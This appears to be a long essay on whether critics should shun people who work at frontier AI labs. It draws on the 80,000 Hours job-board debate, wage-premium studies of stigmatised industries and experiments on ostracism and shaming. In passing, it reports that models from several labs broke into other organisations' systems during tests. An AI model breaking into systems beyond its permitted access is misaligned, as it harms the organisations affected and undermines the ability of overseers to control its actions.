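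A critic may doubt that an alignment researcher is doing anything wrong. The job might be safety-washing, but the critic can't tell that from the job title. The critic could ask whether the team publishes its work, whether it gets the computing power it needs and whether the company has ever delayed a model because of something the team found. Bad answers would be grounds for telling the researcher that the plan is failing, but not for concluding that the researcher is insincere. Knowingly passing off capabilities work as safety research would be worse, as Habryka argued.

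Shunning a new graduate on a work visa would hurt them a lot and achieve almost nothing. In the United States, someone who loses a job on the common H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, and the next applicant could do most of the same work. A critic would do better to explain their concerns and help the graduate find another employer. The case for leniency weakens with time, and if the graduate has a green card and a senior post five years later, critics should judge them as a senior researcher.

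An office cook at an AI lab helps the company run slightly better by feeding the people who build AI. This is a clear case of association, and none of the tests supports punishing the cook for it. Miller hoped that caterers would refuse the labs' business, but a catering firm that turns down a contract is boycotting a company, which is quite different from snubbing a cook who needs the wages.

Oliver Habryka distinguished people "responsible" for building superintelligence from those merely "associated" with it. He admitted that the public will never have a perfect picture of who causes what, but thought critics could still help direct pressure at the right people. His distinction clearly separates a lab's chief executive from its cook, but is less helpful for the staff in between. If responsibility means making a difference, an easily replaced engineer may have little of it. If knowingly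 taking part is enough, as Christopher Kutz's account of complicity suggests, a keen recruiter may be responsible too.

### Better and worse labs

Someone might also treat employees differently depending on where they work. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* compared the labs in 2024 and preferred companies that acknowledge catastrophic risk and have teams to address it. These criteria favoured OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind over Meta. The article also cited AI Lab Watch, a website that scored companies' safety practices and put Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind.

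The gap is less clear in late 2026. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. Models from all three companies the article preferred, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A ranking can also reward secrecy, because companies that publish long accounts of their failures give critics more to hold against their staff.

A company's record matters more for some jobs than for others. The 80,000 Hours article tentatively suggests that protecting powerful models from thieves is useful however irresponsible the company is, but that the usefulness of working in its communications department depends on how responsible it is. Security work mostly prevents a specific harm, while communications work helps the company do whatever it was going to do anyway. The article advises against jobs in sales, fundraising, operations or general research unless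 people trust the company enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed.

A lab's good safety record could partly excuse its salespeople, while a security engineer may not need an excuse even at a reckless lab. The salespeople's excuse holds only if their lab lowers the risk. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* denies that any careful lab does, because the leading labs spend most of their resources on making systems more powerful and nobody can know in advance how powerful a system can become before it causes a catastrophe. A reader who accepts this has no reason to judge Anthropic's engineers less harshly than Meta's, except that Anthropic's may have had better grounds for mistakenly believing that their lab lowered the risk.

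### What an employee should find out first

An engineer can claim to have made an honest mistake only if they made some effort to avoid it. How much effort is enough depends on the stakes and on what an outsider can learn about the lab. A lab's cook doesn't need to study AI alignment, but a researcher who will spend years making models more powerful should be able to state the case against doing so.

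Applicants should first establish what the job will involve. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* mentions companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk. Applicants should ask who decides what the team works on, and what happened the last time the team objected to a release. They should also judge the company by what it has spent money on or given up, since promises are easy to make. Its staff will mostly answer honestly, but they work there because they believe in the company, so applicants also need to talk to former employees and critics.

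Former staff may not be free to answer applicants' questions. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. An applicant in 2023 could have asked every sensible question and still got a false picture. It would be unfair to blame that applicant for joining, though perhaps not for staying after the facts came out.

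Applicants also need to consider what could stop them from leaving. Shares that they receive only after several years make it harder to quit, as does a social life made up entirely of colleagues. The article recommends keeping savings and outside friends, but shunning would make that advice harder to follow. An employee could also write down, before starting, what would make them resign. Otherwise they could easily accept each new compromise because it is only slightly worse than the last.

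In a forum exchange about Anthropic, one commenter argued that employees must keep checking after they join whether the company is working towards something terrible, and must speak up if its leaders lobby against regulation. He allowed that they might already be doing so, and stressed that he was not calling everyone at Anthropic bad. The person he was debating did not accept so strong an obligation. At 23, they had taken a job on a secret project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, knowing that secrecy might distort their judgement, and they still thought such risks were sometimes sensible to take. They also suspected that Anthropic had done good by advancing the most capable models, and that more protest from staff would have made the world worse.

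Both could be partly right. A person may take a job with uncertain effects, as most people do, but the larger the possible harm, the greater their duty to look into it. An employee who has done so and disagrees with the critics has met that duty, but one who has never looked has not, even if the company turns out to be harmless.

### The 80,000 Hours job board

The best-developed proposal for a limited sanction would penalise a company by no longer advertising its jobs, without targeting its employees' friendships. On 3 July 2024, a forum user called Raemon posted *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*. Raemon thought that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, probably ran the largest channel through which effective altruists found jobs at companies like OpenAI.

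Raemon objected to OpenAI's conduct. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems much smarter than people, but by Raemon's account gave it nothing close to that. Raemon also cited the secret agreements and a statement by Helen Toner, a former board member, that Altman had misled the board. Raemon accepted that a few skilled people with a clear plan might do good at OpenAI. But a public job board sends strangers there, and Raemon thought the company should now have to prove that it deserved them.

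Raemon wanted to leave OpenAI a way back into good standing but struggled to describe one. Raemon thought an apology from Altman would not count for much but his departure would, and that it might also help if senior leaders admitted how the company had broken its commitments and held Altman to account.

The manager of the job board agreed that OpenAI "has demonstrated a significant level of manipulativeness", according to the LessWrong copy of the post, but he still wanted to list some of its jobs because the board recommends roles, not employers. He had already limited the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company wants to stop rivals from stealing its models, and that everyone is safer if it succeeds. He would reconsider listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its stated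 goal to put less weight on safety.

Raemon thought he was trusting the company's own descriptions too much, and estimated a 60% chance that one of the listed alignment jobs was really capabilities work. By the earlier formula, that might be enough to stop advertising the job, since the company can easily advertise it elsewhere, but nowhere near enough to shun the person who took it. If Raemon's figure held for 100 such jobs, shunning everyone in them would punish 40 people for doing real safety work.

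Other commenters focused on how readers would interpret a listing. One doubted that anyone who hadn't heard of OpenAI before seeing it on 80,000 Hours would contribute much to safety, whereas someone hesitating about working there might take the listing as approval. Habryka compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useless if it can't give bad ratings, and recalled how much harm had come from people trusting what effective altruists said about FTX. Another commenter suggested two lists, one for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and one for promising jobs anywhere else. The manager changed the disclaimers but continued to list the jobs.

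One of his examples of a good place to work was OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that the company has since dissolved the team and given its duties to other groups. People who joined in 2024 may have done two years of useful work first, but the company had the power to abolish the team they worked for.

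Miller later asked why the board still listed dozens of lab jobs, including some that he said were in capabilities and lobbying. The manager asked him for examples and said that the policy excluded capabilities roles at frontier companies. He also rejected a common defence of listing harmful jobs, that a reader might do less harm in one than the next applicant would. He would not advertise a job on those grounds because doing so was "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger".

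A critic who commented on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* suggested that, instead of removing high-risk jobs, the job board could flag them, put them in a separate category or make readers go through the article on working at labs first. The critic was more worried that approval from 80,000 Hours had led principled people to join the labs when they would otherwise have accepted low pay at universities, leaving fewer independent experts to criticise the labs or advise governments.

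The current policy keeps the manager's distinction. 80,000 Hours says on its job board that it endorses the roles it lists, not the organisations, and that it thinks it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good". It also says that staff normally spend less than a minute on each role at a familiar organisation, so an applicant who relies on the listing has not investigated very much. In November 2026 the board showed 39 open roles at Anthropic, 28 at OpenAI and 28 at Google DeepMind, and labelled all of them as safety, policy or security jobs.

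Two other facts affect how much weight to give these listings. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that in July the organisation stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Experienced readers therefore see fewer alternatives to AI work. Also, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this connection, and nothing suggests that it determined which jobs to list, but applicants comparing the two companies would be wise to seek advice elsewhere as well.

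### Too weak, or too easily abandoned

Opponents of shunning doubt that angry people will respect these limits. Applying the six tests takes patience, and someone who has just concluded that a stranger may kill their children is unlikely to have much. The 2025 LessWrong thread began with a plea for courage, but within a few replies the discussion had turned to Adolf Eichmann, even though the forum's members pride themselves on careful reasoning. One participant in the job-board discussion thought blunt public language could turn minor quarrels into major fights, because people who feel attacked start to vilify the other side.

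This is a good objection to naming people in public, because a critic can't undo what thousands of strangers do in response. It is weaker against a private conversation or a withheld reference, which strangers can't easily join. Defenders of limits should therefore prefer private penalties when those are enough, and reserve public ones for people who hold public power.

Miller made the opposite complaint in a comment on Raemon's proposal, calling it "mealy-mouthed" to approve of some lab jobs in the hope of influencing the companies from inside. He predicted that this would not influence their managers and would weaken any attempt to stigmatise the industry. If safety staff remain respectable, a lab can point to them whenever someone calls it reckless, and engineers can avoid the stigma by asking for a new job title.

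A selective rule can still be clear. "Don't make these systems more powerful" is about as simple as "don't work there", and it spares staff such as cooks. But Miller is right that selectivity gives up a good deal of pressure. Under the tests, most of a lab's staff are exempt, and sanctions fall mainly on its leaders and senior researchers. These people have money, admirers and each other's company, so they are much harder to deter than a graduate who would be miserable without the approval of old friends, though the graduate has done much less to deserve sanctions.

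## Whether stigma deprives an industry of workers

Miller's plan to empty the labs works only if people refuse jobs they would otherwise have taken and employers cannot win them back with higher pay. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) traces the economics of this to Adam Smith. Smith wrote in 1776 that actors and opera singers were paid exorbitantly because the public despised their profession. He predicted that if the prejudice faded, more people would go on the stage and the pay would fall. Opera singers are now respected and the best of them are still rich, so talent presumably explained some of the high pay Smith saw. Most studies of stigma and pay have the same difficulty separating the effect of stigma from other reasons for high pay.

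### Stigma as a pay cut

Someone who expects to lose friends over a job can treat the loss as a pay cut. The employer then has to raise the salary, manage with fewer people, or do some of both.

Suppose that AI researchers earn $500,000 a year and that each would give up $50,000 a year to be rid of the stigma. The result depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply measures how strongly workers respond to pay, and here a 1% rise attracts 2% more of them. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly employers respond, and here a 1% rise in pay leads them to employ 0.5% fewer people. As long as the stigma is small compared with the salary:

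pay rise = cost of stigma × supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Pay therefore rises by about $40,000 ($50,000 × 2 ÷ 2.5). That is 8% of the salary, so the labs employ about 4% fewer researchers. The workers' side gives the same answer, since the job pays $40,000 more but feels $50,000 worse, and this net loss of $10,000, or 2% of the salary, drives away 4% of them. A lab with 1,000 researchers would shrink to 960, while its payroll would grow from $500 million to about $518 million. Researchers who don't care what outsiders think would be $40,000 better off.

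Other elasticities give different results for the same $50,000 stigma:

| Situation | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Pay rise | Fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 0.5 | $40,000 | 4% |
| Rich employer that hardly notices salaries | 2 | 0.1 | $47,600 | 1% |
| Employer that watches its costs | 2 | 2 | $25,000 | 10% |
| Workers whose skills are worth little elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.5 | $14,300 | 1.4% |
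| Workers with many equally good offers | 10 | 0.5 | $47,600 | 4.8% |

Miller thinks AI researchers are easy to deter because they can find well-paid work elsewhere. In this model, better alternatives for workers only increase the fall in employment from 4% to 4.8%. The fall could never exceed 5%, because at that point the employer is covering the whole $50,000. The employer's willingness to pay matters much more. A company will pay much more to keep its researchers if it expects each to bring in many times their salary, or if salaries are a small part of its costs.

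To halve the labs' staff in the starting example, the stigma would have to be as bad for each researcher as losing about $1.6 million a year. Employers would cut half the jobs only if pay reached $2 million, and half the researchers would stay even if that pay, less the stigma, were worth only about $350,000 to them. These figures are only illustrative, because elasticities rarely stay the same over such a wide range, but they suggest that disapproval at parties is far from enough to empty a lab.

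The model counts people but doesn't account for how much each contributes. If talent is so scarce that a lab cannot replace its best researcher, losing that one person might slow it down more than losing the other 39. But the lab knows this and will offer that researcher far more than $40,000 to stay.

The model also assumes that stigma bothers everyone equally. In the version that Schneider and colleagues use, a person accepts a job if:

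pay − effort − (the person's moral concern × how immoral the job seems) ≥ value of their next best option

If a lab needs 1,000 researchers and 1,500 qualified people have no moral concern about the work, it can fill every post without paying extra. Those who do have concerns will work elsewhere, and the lab will be no smaller.

### What workers give up for a better employer

In *What price the moral high ground?*, the economist Robert Frank (1996) imagined two otherwise identical jobs writing advertisements, one for a charity and the other for a product that makes people ill. He argued that at equal pay, too many people would apply to the charity and too few to the other firm, so the firm would have to pay more. In an older survey he cites, 43% of college students called it highly important that an ideal job let them help others, and another 44% gave it medium importance. But students can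 say this without giving anything up, and Frank points out that such answers don't show how much pay people would sacrifice.

Frank therefore looked at wages in a large sample of college graduates. He reports that even crude measures of a job's moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than the usual measures of workers' skills did. Women chose the more morally satisfying jobs more often, but men who chose them gave up just as much pay. This fits the idea that people accept lower pay for a clear conscience. However, morally satisfying jobs may also be more interesting or less exhausting, which could explain some of the lower pay.

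An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only what workers know about the employer. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) advertised short-term jobs online and told a random subset of applicants about the employer's good works. According to Columbia Business School, where she teaches, she used Elance, a site for freelancers such as programmers and designers, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small, very low-paid tasks. All applicants could state the lowest pay they would accept. In the first experiment, the message lowered the pay they asked for only slightly on average, though the best performers gave up the extra pay they otherwise demanded. In the second, applicants who saw the message asked for 44% less.

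The second result is large, but it concerns a good reputation, and a bad one may not have an equal and opposite effect. The applicants may also have been acting out of self-interest. Burbano told Columbia Business School that even purely selfish workers prefer a responsible employer, because they expect a company that treats outsiders well to treat its staff well too. A lab with a poor safety record could still have a reputation for looking after its engineers. A freelancer taking a brief job also has much less at stake than a researcher choosing where to spend five years.

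### Pay in disreputable industries

Schneider and colleagues compared what various industries paid between 2010 and 2016 with how immoral people in Switzerland thought those industries were. They first picked 20 industries themselves and had 177 students rate them. They then asked research assistants who didn't know the study's purpose to choose 50 others, and collected ratings from 45 more students and 303 people broadly representative of the population.

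In the first comparison, industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8% more. In the second, they paid 7.4% more using the students' ratings and 9.1% more using the public's. These estimates control for workers' age, experience and management duties, and for the industry's size and sales. But the six supposedly immoral industries in the first list included banking and moneylending, and banks have other reasons to pay well. The estimate also fell by more than a third when someone else chose the industries. The Swiss figures make it plausible that immoral industries pay a premium, but they don't show that immorality causes it.

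To test for cause, the researchers created a small labour market with 240 participants. In each of 15 rounds, each member of a group of six named the lowest pay they would accept for advising a stranger, and a computer hired whoever asked for the least. Workers in some groups gave honest advice. Those in other groups had to recommend the only option out of ten that earned the stranger nothing and took a child's malaria treatment away from UNICEF. Everyone could see the photographs of those who had worked and what they had earned.

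The dishonest job paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round than the honest one, for which pay was settling near 2.9 francs. Employers also filled about 1.2 fewer posts per round when the job was dishonest. The premium did not shrink over the rounds, even though people who refused the work could see others earning more from it. So moral aversion can both raise pay and reduce employment, as the model predicts. However, these imaginary employers would not pay above a set limit, so a company with enough money could have filled more of the posts.

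In a second experiment with 354 people, the researchers fixed the number of harmful jobs at four and had computers do any that people would not do for a low enough wage. Harmful work again paid more than harmless work, by about half a franc, but refusing it could not reduce the total amount done. The setup resembles a lab that is determined to fill every post and can always find another applicant.

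*Social stigma and executive compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) provides larger-scale evidence from real careers. It covers large American companies between 1992 and 2012, and only 1,086 of its 82,625 yearly pay records come from alcohol, gambling and tobacco firms. After allowing for company size, performance, risk and governance, Novak and Bilinski found that executives in those three industries earned about $279,000 a year extra in early-1980s dollars, or 24% of the average executive's pay. The premium was about $643,000 in tobacco but less than $200,000 in each of the other two industries, which matches the greater public dislike of smoking.

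Novak and Bilinski tried to rule out that these companies simply need unusually able managers. Finance directors, whose skills transfer easily between industries, also received a premium. Tobacco companies paid more in states that spent more on preventing smoking, and the researchers took that spending as a sign of stronger disapproval. Pay at arms companies rose after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. The last test is weak because the arms companies included military suppliers, and the United States was fighting two wars at the time.

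They also found that stigma can harm an executive's prospects outside the industry. Chief executives in the three industries held 14% fewer seats on other companies' boards, and 35% fewer if they worked in tobacco. Executives who left one of these firms had 68% lower odds of finding another job within five years, though some may not have looked very hard because they had already earned so much. Still, a young researcher might reasonably worry more about future employers than about what friends think now, and employers are among the people Miller hopes to reach.

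Chen, Shen and Wang (2023) also found that managers in these industries were paid more, and that their pay rose faster with the company's performance. *The impact of firm prestige on executive compensation* reports that chief executives of companies on *Fortune* magazine's most-admired list earned about 8% less than other chief executives.

European companies show a different pattern. *Are there any negative career consequences for executives and directors* (Osiichuk, 2022) examined 1,391 companies in 21 EU countries between 2005 and 2020. Executives and board members in alcohol, tobacco and gambling earned no significant premium, and directors there sat on as many outside boards as other directors. A small exception was that tobacco companies offered golden parachutes (large payments to executives who lose their jobs) more often. Europeans may not mind these products enough to stigmatise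 the people who sell them, and Osiichuk cites polls that point this way. Alternatively, enough capable managers may not care. Either explanation would mean that a harmful product does not automatically deter managers.

### Whether the people who accept care less about harm

Before the first Swiss experiment began, participants privately rolled a die and reported the result. They could earn more by exaggerating it, at the possible expense of another participant and UNICEF. Of the 240 participants, 66 lied for gain at least once and never lied against their own interest, and the researchers treated them as less concerned about morality. They offered to do the dishonest job 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. Nearly everyone in both groups wanted the job when the work was honest.

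Several days earlier, participants had also said how willing they would be to work for 26 well-known firms and in 20 industries. Those who later lied about the die were more willing to join the firms and industries that others considered immoral. These were only questionnaire answers, but they fit how participants behaved when money was involved.

The second experiment was closer to the choice a safety researcher faces. Workers had to spread a false claim about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun control. Each could pay 0.2 francs to move less money, whereas the computers that filled unwanted jobs always moved the full amount. A person who cared only about results should therefore have taken the job and paid. Yet the more honest participants were 21.5 percentage points less likely to end up doing the job. Like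 Bernard Williams's chemist George, one person did not want to do the work personally and asked to leave, giving up substantial earnings while knowing that this would not change the final donations.

This should worry critics who want to shame everyone at a lab. If people avoid a tainted employer even when they could reduce the harm by joining, stigma will keep out some who would have done good there. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs combined, the more honest workers took the costly, kinder option 40% of the time and the less honest workers 16%. An employer who replaces more honest workers with less honest ones can expect less restraint, much as in the earlier example of a lab that loses its safety-minded staff first.

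But people who took harmful jobs were not necessarily indifferent to harm. They chose the kinder option about 34% of the time, compared with about 17% for workers in the beneficial jobs, which was the opposite of what Schneider and colleagues had expected. They suggest that better-paid people can afford to be generous, or that people try to make up for work they are ashamed of. After they adjusted for pay, the gap narrowed to about 10 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

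This is also hard to apply to AI because lab employees disagree about whether their work is wrong. Only 11.6% of the participants thought it ethical to move money to the National Rifle Association, so most of those who took the job believed they were doing something wrong. In a lab, stigma might select for people who care less about morality, or merely for people who are more optimistic about AI, and those two groups would behave very differently in a crisis.

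### Tobacco, Dow Chemical and Facebook

An industry can shrink because workers avoid it or because customers stop buying, so testing whether stigma is the cause means looking at pay as well as the number of staff. When workers stay away, employment falls but pay tends to rise. When customers stop buying, employers need fewer people, and pay tends to fall too. A new law can have either effect, depending on whether it restricts what companies sell or makes the job riskier.

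In 2015, British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International both told their shareholders that their image could make recruiting difficult, according to Schneider and colleagues. Companies list many possible risks in such documents, but both had also run campaigns since the late 1990s to improve their image among recruits. Novak and Bilinski mention an Australian journalist who visited British American Tobacco's local headquarters to find out why people worked there, and one manager brought up the higher salary. The large American pay premium is consistent with that answer. Taxes, health warnings, better machines and people giving up smoking can also reduce a cigarette company's staff without any worker feeling ashamed. After decades of very strong public disapproval, tobacco companies still have managers, though they pay more for them, at least in America.

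Dow Chemical made napalm for the American military during the Vietnam War, and students tried to stop its recruiters from interviewing on campus. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police clubbed demonstrators who had occupied a building where Dow was holding interviews. Such protests made Dow notorious, but they are poor evidence of whether it had trouble hiring chemists. Protesters who studied subjects such as history were probably never going to apply, and chemists who couldn't get to an interview might have applied by post. Dow stopped making napalm in 1969 after losing the contract to another company, which then supplied the military.

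The Facebook case is the closest comparison to the AI labs because it involved highly paid software engineers with many other offers. In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The following year CNBC, citing former recruiters, reported that far fewer candidates were accepting Facebook's job offers. Facebook denied the decline and disputed the figures. The recruiters had seen the offers go out, but outsiders could not check their numbers, and the company had an interest in denying them.

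Even if the recruiters were right, a fall in accepted offers does not necessarily mean a fall in hiring. Suppose that a company wants 100 engineers and the share who accept drops from 80% to 50%. It has to make 200 offers instead of 125, but if the extra 75 candidates are as good, it loses only time and money. Facebook's workforce continued to grow, though it may have had to settle for weaker candidates or offer higher pay. Its share price also fell sharply in the second half of 2018, and since it paid engineers partly in shares, some candidates may have turned it down for financial reasons.

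Pornography is a more extreme example, since people have looked down on it for centuries and it still finds plenty of performers and programmers. A defender of stigma can fairly reply that a film needs only a few people and some cheap equipment, whereas a frontier model needs a large skilled team, enormous computing power and patient investors, so disapproval can hinder it in more ways. The academic fields that Miller says stigma crushed lost grants and access to leading journals as well as recruits, which reduced the demand for researchers along with the supply. Stigma could shrink an industry this way, whereas employers who were short only of recruits would just pay more. To have the same effect on AI, critics would have to put off investors and customers, not just engineers.

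### Recruitment at the AI labs

Young people became noticeably more negative about AI in 2026. Big Technology's *AI’s Public Relations Emergency* describes graduates booing mentions of AI at ceremonies in Florida, Tennessee and Arizona, where they drowned out Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It also cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and 48% strongly opposed it.

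Neither the booing nor the poll isolates the effect of stigma on recruitment to AI labs. The article attributes much of the graduates' anger to fear that AI will take the entry-level jobs they want. Someone with that fear might refuse to work at a lab, or might decide that a lab is the safest place to work. People who don't want a data centre next door may be worried about noise and electricity bills. The labs also don't need most graduates to like them, because they hire a small number of people with rare skills, many of whom already admire the work.

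Hiring and retention figures are also easy to misread. The dozens of lab vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board could mean that the companies are growing or that they can't fill existing jobs. Employees may stay for years out of loyalty or because they would lose shares by leaving. Some people resign over safety, but a person who leaves because the company ignored a warning is responding to the company's conduct rather than to social disapproval. Staff who hide their employer on dates clearly feel some stigma, but they have not quit.

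The summer of 2026 might allow a better test. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins in July, while Google's became public only in September. If the share of candidates accepting offers fell at the first two companies in August but held steady at Google, with pay unchanged, their reputations would be a likely cause. A researcher would still have to ask the candidates why they refused, because some may have been ashamed to join OpenAI, while others may not have wanted to arrive when it had just paused part of its training.

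## How people react to shunning

Stigma rarely drives everyone out of a company, partly because the employer can pay people more to put up with it, so critics also need to know how it affects those who stay. Those employees may reform, by changing what they work on or eventually quitting. They may also hide where they work, become more attached to the company, or retaliate. Psychologists and economists have observed all of these reactions, though mostly in laboratory games where people had far less at stake than an AI researcher does.

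### Reform in a cooperation game

*Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (2014) reports the most encouraging result for defenders of shunning. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz had 216 people play several rounds of a game in small groups, which changed between rounds. In each round, players decided how much money to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenters increased and shared equally among the group. A selfish player could keep everything and still get a share of what the others gave.

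Some participants played only this basic game. Others could send a note about a former partner to that person's next group. In a third version, the next group could also vote to exclude the person.

Players readily warned strangers about selfish partners, and the strangers used the warnings to decide whom to exclude. This made it safer for everyone else to be generous. The excluded players became more generous when they returned to the game, giving about as much as players who had never been excluded.

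That is what Miller would hope for, but these players were in an easier position than a capabilities researcher would be. They knew exactly why the group had rejected them, their exclusion was brief, and they could correct the problem in the next round for a small sum. A researcher who wanted to satisfy Miller would have to give up a career and then endure months of disgrace.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether the selfish players had become less selfish or had only learned that selfishness left them worse off. The difference hardly matters for deterrence as long as somebody is watching. It matters more at an AI lab, where outsiders see very little of what an engineer does.

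### How exclusion feels, and whom it drives people towards

In *Cyberostracism* (2000), the psychologist Kipling Williams, with Christopher Cheung and Wilma Choi, recruited 1,486 people from 62 countries to play an online game in which three players toss a disc to one another. A computer controlled the other two players, though the participants didn't know this. The less often these players threw them the disc, the worse the participants felt, and the less they felt they belonged or had control.

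Being left out also hurts people when they have no reason to care what the other players think. In a later experiment, Karen Gonsalkorale and Williams told Australian students that the other players supported the Ku Klux Klan, the American white-supremacist group. Being left out by people they despised still hurt the students. The OpenAI researcher originally called it a nice bonus to be ostracised by people who compared them to Nazis, but may therefore have minded it more than the comment suggested.

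We can't predict what people will do next from their hurt feelings alone. In a second experiment in *Cyberostracism*, being ignored by other players made participants more likely to go along with a new group's wrong answers on a simple visual task. That group had not rejected them, so the experiment doesn't show that lab employees would conform to the critics who shunned them.

In several experiments that Jon Maner and colleagues reported in *Does Social Exclusion Motivate Interpersonal Reconnection?* (2007), people who felt excluded became keener to meet and work with others, but not with the people who had excluded them. A shunned engineer would probably turn to colleagues rather than to the critics. Shunning might change the engineer's mind if those colleagues shared the critics' doubts, or if the engineer had no colleagues to turn to, but neither is common at a company with thousands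 of well-paid staff.

Exclusion can also make people aggressive. Wayne Warburton, Williams and David Cairns had participants play a similar game of catch, then made them listen to unpleasant blasts of noise, which only some could control. Each participant then chose how much hot sauce to give a stranger who disliked spicy food. Those who had been left out of the game and could not control the noise served more than four times as much as any other group. Excluded participants who could control the noise were no more aggressive than those who had been included.

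The stranger had done nothing to them, so this was not ordinary revenge. The behaviour fits the idea that people who have lost control over one thing try to regain it elsewhere. If that applies outside the laboratory, a penalty that the employee can end by doing something specific should provoke less hostility than one the employee cannot end. But choosing hot sauce for a stranger is very different from leaking a critic's private messages, and nobody has shown that people who do the first would also do the second.

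### Punishing the people who cooperate

People can also punish those who help the group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 groups from cities including Boston, Copenhagen, Muscat and Chengdu.

Four players each received 20 tokens. Each token a player put into the common fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group received 1.6 but the giver got back less than half. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens. If one kept everything while the rest gave everything, that player ended up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

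In one version, players could see what each of the others had given and pay to punish them. Each token spent took three from the target, so four tokens were enough to bring the selfish player down from 44 to 32, which is what that player would have had if everyone had cooperated. The players stayed together for ten rounds but did not find out who had punished them.

In Boston, players mostly punished selfish players, and contributions averaged 18 tokens out of 20. In some other cities, many players punished people who had given at least as much as they had, which is called antisocial punishment. Contributions in Athens averaged only 5.7 tokens, though players there had the same power to punish. Antisocial punishment was more common in societies where people trusted the law less and disapproved less of acts such as dodging taxes and fares.

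Revenge probably explains some of it. A selfish player who has just lost tokens can guess that the most generous players were responsible, since they had the most reason to be annoyed. Herrmann and colleagues found that people who had been punished in one round tended to punish more in the next. The experiment therefore gives critics a reason to expect retaliation, at least from targets who don't accept their right to punish, but not a way to predict how often it would happen in San Francisco.

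### When people disagree about the rules

Players in these games mostly agree on what counts as cooperating, because keeping 20 tokens costs the others money and everyone can see the amount. An AI engineer and a critic disagree about whether taking a job at the lab counts as cooperating. An engineer who believes that careful companies make extinction less likely sees taking the job as putting tokens into the fund, and so sees a snub as antisocial punishment.

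Nikos Nikiforakis, Charles Noussair and Tom Wilkening studied a milder disagreement in *Normative Conflict and Feuds* (2012). In some groups, all players benefited equally from the common fund, so it was fairly obvious that they should contribute equally. In other groups, some players benefited more than others. A person there could reasonably think that everyone should contribute the same amount or that everyone should end up with the same amount, and these two rules required different contributions.

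Players could punish each other and then respond to the punishment. When the two ideas of fairness conflicted, punishment was much more likely to start a feud, with each side repeatedly retaliating. The threat of a feud kept contributions up, but players lost as much from fighting as they gained from the extra cooperation.

This experiment is closer to the quarrel about AI than the other games are, and it counts against shunning honest optimists. But the players were only arguing about how to divide some money, whereas a critic who expects human extinction would accept a damaging feud if it slowed the labs down. The experiment also shows why each side may think the other started the feud, since a punishment that one player considers fair looks like an attack to someone following the other rule.

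### Disapproval with a way back

In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that shame can reduce crime or increase it, depending on how people treat the offender. In reintegrative shaming, they condemn the act but continue to treat the offender as a decent member of the community, and eventually make clear that the matter is over. In stigmatising shaming, they treat the offender as a bad person and never formally take that back. Braithwaite expected stigmatised offenders to seek out others in the same position, who would give them the respect they had lost and more reasons to break the law.

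His theory led to a set of trials that began in Canberra in 1995. Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and colleagues randomly sent some offenders to court and others to a restorative conference, where a police officer brought the offender together with family, friends and usually the victim. They discussed the harm the offence had done and agreed on how the offender should repair it.

In 2000, Sherman, Strang and Daniel Woods reported how the conferences affected reoffending. Among violent offenders under 30, conferences led to about 38 fewer offences a year per 100 offenders than court did. For young shoplifters and other young property offenders, conferences made no clear difference. Drink drivers who went to a conference committed about six more offences a year per 100 than those who went to court, possibly because courts could take away their licences.

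The result for violence is large, but that trial had only about 100 participants, while the drink-driving trial had 900. A conference also differs from a court hearing in many ways. For example, the offender hears from the victim and can apologise, and an apology may do more good than shame. We therefore can't tell from the trials how much of any benefit came from the kind of shaming Braithwaite recommended.

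Drink driving, the offence for which conferences did slightly worse, is also the closest of these offences to what critics accuse lab employees of doing, because most drink drivers put others at risk without having hurt anyone yet. Many had no victim to meet, so their conferences relied on friends and people speaking for the community. An engineer who met the critics would be in much the same position.

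The engineer would also be less likely to admit having done anything wrong. The police referred only offenders who accepted responsibility, so the trials provide very little evidence about shaming people who think they are right. Sherman and Strang later found that, among about two dozen young Aboriginal property offenders, those who went to conferences were arrested far more often afterwards than those who went to court. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but Aboriginal people had good historical reasons to distrust a meeting run by the police. Even kind shaming may fail if offenders don't accept the authority of the people doing it.

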